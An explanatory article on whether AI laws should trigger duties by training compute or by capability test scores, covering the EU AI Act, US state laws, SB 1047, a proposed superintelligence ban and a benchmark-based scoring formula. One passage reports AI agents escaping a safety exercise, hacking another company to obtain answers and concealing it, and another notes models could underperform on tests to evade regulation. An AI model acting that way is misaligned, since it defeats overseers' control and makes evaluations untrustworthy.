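# Capability test results as a legal trigger for AI obligations

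## What a legal trigger is, and why training compute is the usual one

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence put duties such as safety reports or outside audits on only a small class of models, so each law must define which models belong to that class. A trigger is the fact that, once established, makes a legal duty apply to a model or its developer. Triggers are also common outside AI. In the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, the trigger for special duties on online platforms is an average of 45 million or more monthly users in the Union.

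The usual trigger for AI models is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A law of this kind sets a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, and covers the models above it. The main alternative is a capability trigger, which depends on what a model can do, as shown by tests or judged against a description in the law.

### Compute, capability and risk

Legislators who want to single out dangerous models can measure an input to the model, the model's abilities, or the harm that may follow from its use. Compute is an input, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second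 to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips seldom run at full speed. Heim and Koessler put the price of the computing for a run of that size at roughly $70 million in 2024, excluding staff and experiments.

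The American laws count compute only for foundation models. They use the same wording to define a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This definition covers the models behind general chatbots but not a model that only predicts protein shapes.

Capability means the ability to complete concrete tasks. Researchers often measure it with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A capability evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a model can do. It may use benchmarks or red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model more deeply, using less standardised methods.

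Risk is the chance and the size of harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) addresses death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The likelihood of such harm depends partly on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. A model can therefore become more or less risky while its abilities stay the same.

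Compute is linked to risk only through several steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is the amount of error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. The relation between compute and loss is regular enough that researchers have fitted curves to it, known as scaling laws, but the relation between loss and capability is less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a benchmark of simple arithmetic, and that scores then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but regulators often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a model can break into a network. After examining each link, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very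 crude proxy" for risk.

Some invented numbers show why the length of this chain matters. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.7 between capability and risk, and suppose each quantity depends only on the one before it, and does so linearly. The correlations then multiply, so compute correlates with risk at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Capability correlates with risk at 0.70, which is why a capability trigger is attractive. But regulators see only a test score, not capability itself. If the score correlates with capability at 0.7, it correlates with risk at only 0.49, which is no better than compute. Compute itself can be measured with very little error. Much of the dispute over capability triggers is therefore about how well the tests measure capability.

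### What the current laws count

The first compute threshold in force was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order, but California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same figure, and Illinois adopted it in SB 315. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make it federal law. The EU AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model above a lower figure, 10^25 FLOP, is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model, for short), and the developer may try to rebut the presumption.

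| Law or bill | What brings a model in | Higher tiers by company size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption; the European Commission can also designate models on other criteria | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Enacted, not yet in effect |
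| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending; then revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Bill, not enacted |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as its starting date. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor don't begin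 until January 2028.

The federal bill is much less certain. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one cosponsor was pressing in late August for a committee vote in September. By September 17, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill lapses if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. If it did pass, it would bar states from imposing new duties on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

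The company-size tiers sort developers by their financial means, not by compute or capability. Under the FRONTIER Act, every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish a transparency report for each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers in the large tier would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Only those in the very large tier would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore have quite different duties because one earns more.

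A compute threshold also needs a rule for which training counts. The New York, Illinois and federal texts add together the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial changes by the developer. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) Heim and Koessler would count only the original run. They found that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the original run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. The choice of rule can matter for a model near the threshold. For example, a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of original training and another 14% of fine-tuning has a total of about 1.03 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold, but it stays under if only the original run counts. Heim and Koessler's percentages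 also predate the reasoning models of late 2024 and after, which developers train with far more reinforcement learning, so the choice probably matters more now.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for training compute mostly on practical grounds. It is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. Large training runs cost so much that companies plan them closely, so they can estimate the compute before training starts. A regulator can then ask for precautions during training, such as strong security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

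Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to evade. With a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute also cuts the capability that made the model worth regulating. A benchmark threshold lacks this protection, since a developer could train a model to do badly on the test and well at the task. Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. This advantage shrinks as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. At that rate, their $70 million training run would cost about $17 million after four years. The revenue tiers in the American laws now help spare smaller organizations, as the price of compute was supposed to do.

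Compute is still not a good measure of danger, and Heim and Koessler accept that capability is more closely tied to risk. They propose that a crude measure should trigger light and provisional duties, while burdensome or final ones should wait for a more precise measure. A compute threshold should therefore serve as a first filter that picks out the models a regulator ought to know about and the developer ought to examine. Capability evaluations and risk assessments then determine which safeguards each model needs. A few precautions can start at the compute threshold, provided the developer may drop them if the tests show they were unnecessary.

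The state laws follow this design in part. Illinois uses compute to decide which developers its law covers, and revenue to decide which of them must write a safety framework. In that framework, the developer must define thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk" and describe how it applies safeguards when its assessments show they are needed. So capability already matters in American law, but only for developers the law covers, and they set the thresholds themselves. Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, a regulator could require particular safeguards based on capability test results.

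In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model does not belong in the regulated class. The law defines that class by capability and treats compute as evidence of capability.

Any fixed threshold will also need revision. Heim and Koessler see reason to lower it as better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and to raise it if evidence shows that the covered models are harmless. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as technology develops. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the federal threshold but not lower it. If dangerous abilities began to appear in models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

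### Why others want capability to count

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, is the most direct recent criticism of compute thresholds. Developers need less and less training compute to reach the same ability. They can also avoid a large training run by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do much of their computing when a user asks a question, and a count of training operations leaves that out. Two models of equal ability can therefore fall under different rules. The think tank also argues that the threshold will cover too many models. The first model to pass 10^26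 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, came out only in February 2025, but the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Changing the threshold cannot fix both problems, because lowering it would cover more harmless models and raising it would miss more dangerous ones. The think tank wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write and update a definition based on the capabilities that bear on catastrophic risk.

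### What a capability trigger has to settle

A developer might distil a model using 2 × 10^25 FLOP that performs as well as others trained with more than 10^26. The model would exceed the EU's compute threshold, but none of the American texts would clearly cover it. A legislature that wanted to regulate such a model based on its capabilities would have to define the relevant capability, choose a test, and set the score at which duties begin. It would have to decide whether that score stays fixed or moves as the best models improve, and which duties apply during training, since a model can't be tested before it exists. It would also have to specify how hard testers must try to bring out what the model can do, because a half-hearted test makes almost any model look harmless. Someone would also have to replace tests when every leading model comes close to full marks or the questions leak into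 training data.

A capability trigger also requires people to run the tests, a way to decide who is qualified to run them, and somewhere for developers to dispute results they think are wrong. Developers and their customers constantly modify models, and it is not obvious when a modified copy needs its own test, or how anyone outside the company could confirm the score. A legislature could also keep the compute threshold and add a capability threshold, but it would then have to choose whether to cover models that meet either condition or only those that meet both.

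## How a law can put a capability into words

A legislature that wants to regulate models for their abilities, regardless of training compute, must first describe those abilities in the law. American drafters have done this in two ways. The first is to describe dangerous abilities in general terms and leave others to decide which models have them. The second is to set a compute threshold and add a performance-equivalence clause, which extends the definition to models that perform as well as those above the threshold.

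### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's 2023 order contained a description of the models it regulated as well as a compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces both. The order regulated "dual-use foundation models", which were trained on broad data, worked in a wide range of contexts and contained at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. Such a model also had to show "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

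The words "could be easily modified" matter because a developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and someone else can then remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The order therefore counted a model's underlying ability, even if the model had safeguards against misuse. But it did not say how much work counts as easy. At Heim and Koessler's typical figure of 1% of the original compute, fine-tuning a $70 million model would cost about $700,000. That is a trivial sum for a hostile government but a large one for most criminals, so what counts as easy depends on whose misuse the drafter has in mind.

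"High levels of performance" is just as open to interpretation, because the order named no test or standard of comparison. The weapons example comes closest to being measurable. A tester could give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the real task. The tester would still have to decide how large a difference meets the definition. The deception example offers no comparable measure. The definition also required a minimum number of parameters, so it would have excluded a small distilled model however dangerous it was.

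The order required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for the reporting duties. Until it did so, a compute threshold applied: 10^26 operations for most models, and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A company could therefore work out whether it had to report without deciding whether its model was dangerous.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

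Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on September 23, 2026 that would base a criminal ban on a description of this kind. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. The pause would therefore depend on compute, while the permanent ban would depend on capability. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance in the current Congress and, like the FRONTIER Act, would lapse when that Congress ends.

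The definition changed before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that accompanied Sanders and Casar's announcement on September 3, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in a wide range of fields, or that could easily be modified to do so. The wording on modification is almost the same as in Biden's order. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the word "match" meant that the draft definition arguably covered a model already on the market.

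The bill seems to have dropped the word "match" by the time it was introduced. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill's definition as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and Stan gives the scope as most domains or tasks. This is narrower, but a court would still need to know which humans the bill means, because a model can do better than the average adult in most subjects and worse than a specialist in every one of them. Someone would also have to list the domains before anyone could tell what counts as "most".

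The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test that directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as breaking into networks or resisting shutdown.

The bill would also ban systems that show early signs of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban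 proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

### Whether the ban would cover today's models

Reason's main criticism is that the leading models already have these traits. It cites the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Since one trait is enough, either ability would put those models under the ban.

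Recent incidents support the same conclusion. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites acknowledgments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies. In one case, Axios reports, more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise, attacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. This conduct fits the ordinary meanings of both "hacking" and "deception".

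The research trait is harder to judge. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Narayanan, a computer scientist, warns against reading too much into such figures. Handing a task to an AI system is different from automating it, and automating many tasks is different from automating the whole process, because people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. The bill refers to the "process" of research, so a defence lawyer could make a good argument that a system that automates many research tasks still lacks the trait.

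It would not help with the words "or greatly accelerate". Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It is unclear whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating.

Anthropic's safety policy defines the same idea more exactly. Under the policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress once overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. People who accept this definition still disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. The company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating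 AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that it already has. Putting a number in the definition is progress because the dispute is now about measurement rather than the meaning of a word, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the threshold had been met.

Reason's charge therefore looks right for the leading models, though not for AI in general. The sponsors do not appear to have answered it directly. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which leaves open whether it would pause the most capable ones. The sponsors may not see the charge as an objection. They presented the recent escapes as the reason for the bill, and under their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which makes sense only if some models already have them.

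The severity of the penalties is a better reason to worry about the wording. A company that misjudged a loose phrase in Biden's order would at worst have failed to file a report. According to Reason, this bill's criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer could risk prison over the meaning of "greatly". American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light or provisional duties to a crude measure applies to crude wording too. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) makes a similar distinction about the policy itself, supporting a federal AI agency and accepting that a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposing the permanent ban.

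Even light duties need terms that someone can apply. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require companies to track progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no agreed way to measure this progress, and argues that the duty can't bind anyone until there is one. Agreeing on a measure could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan writes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

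Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, a term that the current bill uses once and does not define. Narayanan also thinks that a fully closed loop, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, would be easier to regulate than superintelligence or compute. Such a law could forbid a particular practice, like training a successor model without human review at set points. An inspector could check a company's records for breaches without having to measure what the model can do.

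### SB 1047's performance-equivalence clause

A description of an ability may be vague, but it does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was meant to get the same benefit without describing any danger. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained above that threshold in 2024. Performance would be measured by "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading foundation models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the addition as an effort to "future-proof" the bill, since better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute.

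"Similar or greater performance" had to be judged against a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and none existed in 2024. The most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 or fewer, and Grok 3 did not pass 10^26 until the following year. A developer would have had to compare a planned model with a hypothetical one, probably by extending the curves that relate compute to performance. The bill also set no margin for "similar", so if the hypothetical model would have scored 88% on a benchmark such as MMLU, a developer could not tell whether 85% was close enough.

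On a literal reading, the phrase "could reasonably be expected" makes the clause depend on how well a model trained with a given quantity of compute should perform, whatever the finished model actually scores. This lets a developer apply the clause before training. But it also means that a model expected to qualify is covered even if it performs poorly. A model that turns out far better than anyone had reason to expect is not covered, though a safety law most needs to reach that kind of model. The clause also left open whose expectations count. A leading laboratory with unpublished methods may get much more out of 5 × 10^24 operations than a newcomer can, and the bill did not specify whether to judge each developer by its own methods or by typical ones.

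The clause fixed its standard of performance at the 2024 level. As methods improve, smaller and smaller training runs reach that standard, so the clause would have covered more models every year, including cheap ones no longer considered advanced.

SB 1047 referred to "benchmarks commonly used" instead of naming particular tests that might soon be useless, but this left it unclear which tests count. Researchers drop benchmarks that have become too easy, so the common tests of 2027 would differ from those of 2024, and someone would have to run older models on the new tests to find the reference score. These benchmarks also measure general performance, so a model could fall under SB 1047 for being good at mathematics and law exams, whereas Biden's order required a high level of ability at dangerous tasks.

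### What 10^26 operations in 2024 equal in 2027

Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. The amount that matches 10^26 operations in 2024 is then 10^26 divided by 3 for every year that has passed. After three years that is 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Assumed yearly fall in compute needed | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
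|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Fivefold | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^23 |

The clause contained no rate, so each developer would have had to choose one. If a company plans a run of 5 × 10^24 operations in 2027, its model is covered at a threefold rate but not at a twofold rate. The cutoff is a rate of about 2.7, and few developers could defend an estimate precise enough to place the rate safely above or below that. The threshold also depends on which months one compares, since January 2027 is just over two years after December 2024, and December 2027 is almost four years after January 2024. At a threefold rate, the threshold for 2027 could be anywhere between about 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

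If the company assumes a twofold rate and a court later decides on threefold, the company will have trained a covered model without carrying out its duties. The word "reasonably" might protect it, but it would find out only in litigation. If it assumes threefold and the true rate is twofold, it will have paid for compliance that the law didn't require. A state agency could publish a figure every year so that developers wouldn't have to guess, but it would need clear authority from the legislature to make the figure binding.

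### How a cost floor reversed the effect

Opponents argued that SB 1047 would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the equivalence clause. Apart from fine-tuned models, which had a separate rule, it covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Because a model now had to meet both conditions, rather than either one as in the May version, the second condition could only narrow the law's coverage, where before it could only widen it.

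*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* finds no immediate change in coverage, because a run above 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million would mean that the floor exempted some models from the start, up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Either way the gap between the two versions would have widened as computing got cheaper. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and that, as in the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. In 2027, $100 million would buy about 2.8 × 10^26 operations, and only models above that amount would be covered. Under the May version, with a threefold efficiency gain, the line would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^24, about 76 times lower. On these assumptions, four models trained in 2027 would fare as follows:

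| Training compute | Cost | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $0.35 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^24 | $1.8 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 | $71 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^26 | $177 million | Covered | Covered |

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold of 10^26, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost floor, which was part of the statute. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to cover efficient new models, it still could not have covered any that cost less than $100 million.

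The opponents had a point about the May version. A start-up or a well-funded university group can afford to train a $1.8 million model, and the clause would have put that model in the same class as the products of the largest companies. Whether that is excessive depends on where the danger comes from. A certain level of ability may be dangerous in itself, for instance because it lets a novice make a weapon. In that case, the danger grows as the ability gets cheaper and more people can train such a model. But if the danger comes mainly from abilities so new that no one has prepared for them, a regulator will have much less reason by 2027 to act on a model that only equals the best of 2024.

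## Turning test scores into a legal line

SB 1047's equivalence clause named no tests and set no margin, so a developer could not tell from a model's scores whether the bill covered it. A formula with a published cutoff would remove that doubt. The most detailed one so far is in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), published in October by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to identify them but does not prescribe a formula. The proposal is its authors' opinion, not Commission policy.

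### The formula, step by step

The regulator first chooses a basket of benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that are public, widely accepted, general in what they measure and still hard enough to separate the best models. They also want them cheap, and suggest a limit of about $1,000 or three days of one skilled person's time. They name six candidates:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options instead of four
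- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks
- SWE-Bench Verified, in which the model repairs real software
- MLE-Bench, in which it carries out machine-learning projects

The paper's worked example uses only the first four, so it has no test of long, independent work, although the paper recommends including at least one in a real basket.

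Next, the regulator runs many models on the tests and puts the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The paper's table has 33 models. The regulator then standardises each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A value of +1 then means the model did one standard deviation better than the average model on that test.

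Principal component analysis then reduces the four columns to a single number for each model. Each model is a point in a space with one axis per test. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is its general capability score. In the paper's data, this component accounts for 69% of the variation between models, and the next two components account for 18% and 6%.

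With the test scores written as fractions, so that 75% is 0.75, the calculation comes down to one line:

Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The subtraction at the end gives the average model a score of zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it lie closest together, so each percentage point marks a bigger difference between models. Once the spread of scores is taken into account, the four tests count almost equally, at between 23% and 26% each.

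Finally, the regulator picks a reference model that it regards as just inside the regulated class and sets the line at that model's score. The authors use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scores 0.99. Two invented models show how the rule works:

| Test | First model | Contribution | Second model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 1.95 | 65% | 1.69 |
| GPQA-diamond | 55% | 1.80 | 42% | 1.37 |
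| MATH-level-5 | 60% | 1.38 | 45% | 1.04 |
| HumanEval | 90% | 1.78 | 85% | 1.68 |
| Constant | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | 1.66 (covered) | | 0.53 (not covered) |

The formula adds the results together, so strength in one subject makes up for weakness in another. A model that loses 10 points on GPQA-diamond can offset the loss with about 14 extra points on MATH-level-5. A statute would also have to fix the number of decimal places, because the published multipliers are rounded and give GPT-4o itself a score of 0.98, just under its own line.

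### Where the line falls

Nine of the 33 models in the paper's table score at least as high as GPT-4o. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters and scores 1.11. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has more than five times as many parameters but scores 0.52, so the rule would not apply to it. Supporters of capability triggers want this kind of result, because the rule depends on performance rather than size.

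The choice of reference model matters far more than the statistical method. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and write that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. If the line moved up to o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scores 2.79, the rule would cover two models in the table instead of nine. If a plain average of the four test scores replaced the whole formula, the line would be GPT-4o's average of 63.8%, and the rule would cover the same nine models. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, with equal weights or weights that the regulator chooses, and recommend it if the regulator wants a rule that a large audience can understand. The simplified version seems better for a law, because a judge can check an average and the principal component adds little except the appearance of precision.

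### A cheaper version in stages

Running every test on models that are plainly too weak is wasteful, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in three stages, with cutoffs they describe as illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cutoffs of 40% and 45%. Only the models that remain take the other tests and receive a full score.

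The wording of the second stage is ambiguous. A model drops out if it scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively", which could mean that failing one test is enough or that the model must fail both. The executive summary supports the first reading, because it exempts models that "perform poorly on individual benchmarks".

Whether a model must fail one test or both to be exempt could decide a real case. Suppose the first invented model had scored 39% on GPQA-diamond instead of 55%. Its full score would be 1.95 + 1.28 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25, or about 1.14, which is still above the line. If one failure is enough, the model is exempt before anyone calculates that score. If it must fail both tests, the rule still covers it because it scored 60% on MATH-level-5. Accepting one failure also helps a developer who wants to avoid the rule, since the model then has to underperform on only one cheap test.

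In the paper's data, the stages work well on either reading. The first removes 19 of the 33 models. The second removes three more if failing one test is enough, or one more if a model must fail both. All nine models above the line get through. The cutoffs are also lenient together, because a model that only just meets all three could not score above 0.76 even with full marks on HumanEval. The stages go wrong only for models with uneven abilities, such as one that is excellent at mathematics and programming but knows little science.

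### Robustness and limits

The study tested whether small changes to the data would change how the models ranked. It compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise on every score, standard deviation 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| The same, 5 points | 0.91 |
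| One of the four benchmarks removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed at random (average of 100 draws) | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed at random (average of 100 draws) | 0.81 |

For noise of 10 points, the annex prints two values, 0.72 and 0.82, apparently by mistake. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical use, although they also call the analysis preliminary. But a law needs the order to be reliable at the line. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.97 means that nine pairs swapped places. Swaps in the middle of the table are harmless, but at the line Mistral Large, at 0.94, sits just below GPT-4o, and an error of a point or two on each test could reverse their order.

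The underlying data also contain plain mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranks 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its text limit before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly ahead of o1-preview. That score is probably a statistical estimate used to fill a missing entry. The paper presents the table as a proof of concept with many known failures. A regulator would have to produce a much cleaner one, since every error in it affects the multipliers.

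Their other reservations concern the method itself. They have not fully shown what the principal component means. The component can only be as general as the tests in the basket, and the results may be unstable because the set of models keeps changing. They also leave open whether the method is a suitable legal tool for classifying systemic-risk models, and want any policy that uses it to allow for a better method later.

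The ADeLe Team, a research group with a rival method, regards the changing set of models as a fundamental flaw. Principal component analysis finds only the abilities on which models differ, so it misses any ability that nearly every model in the table has or nearly every model lacks. The group points to similar earlier studies that found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and tests they used. The flaw could matter a great deal in a safety law, because the method would miss the ability to help a novice with a dangerous task if almost every model in the table had it.

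### The Epoch index, time horizons and demand scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, also gives each model one number, but it uses item response theory, a method exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The expected score is usually 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known results.

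According to the explanatory notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. A regulator would therefore not have to put every model through every test, and could replace a test that is no longer useful without starting a new scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an error range of about 152 to 158.

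The ADeLe Team objects that this scale, too, depends on which models and benchmarks go into it, and those change every few months. A model's score could therefore cross a legal line without any change to the model. A law could address this by freezing one edition of the index for a year at a time. It would also have to specify whose edition counts, because Anthropic calculates its own internal version.

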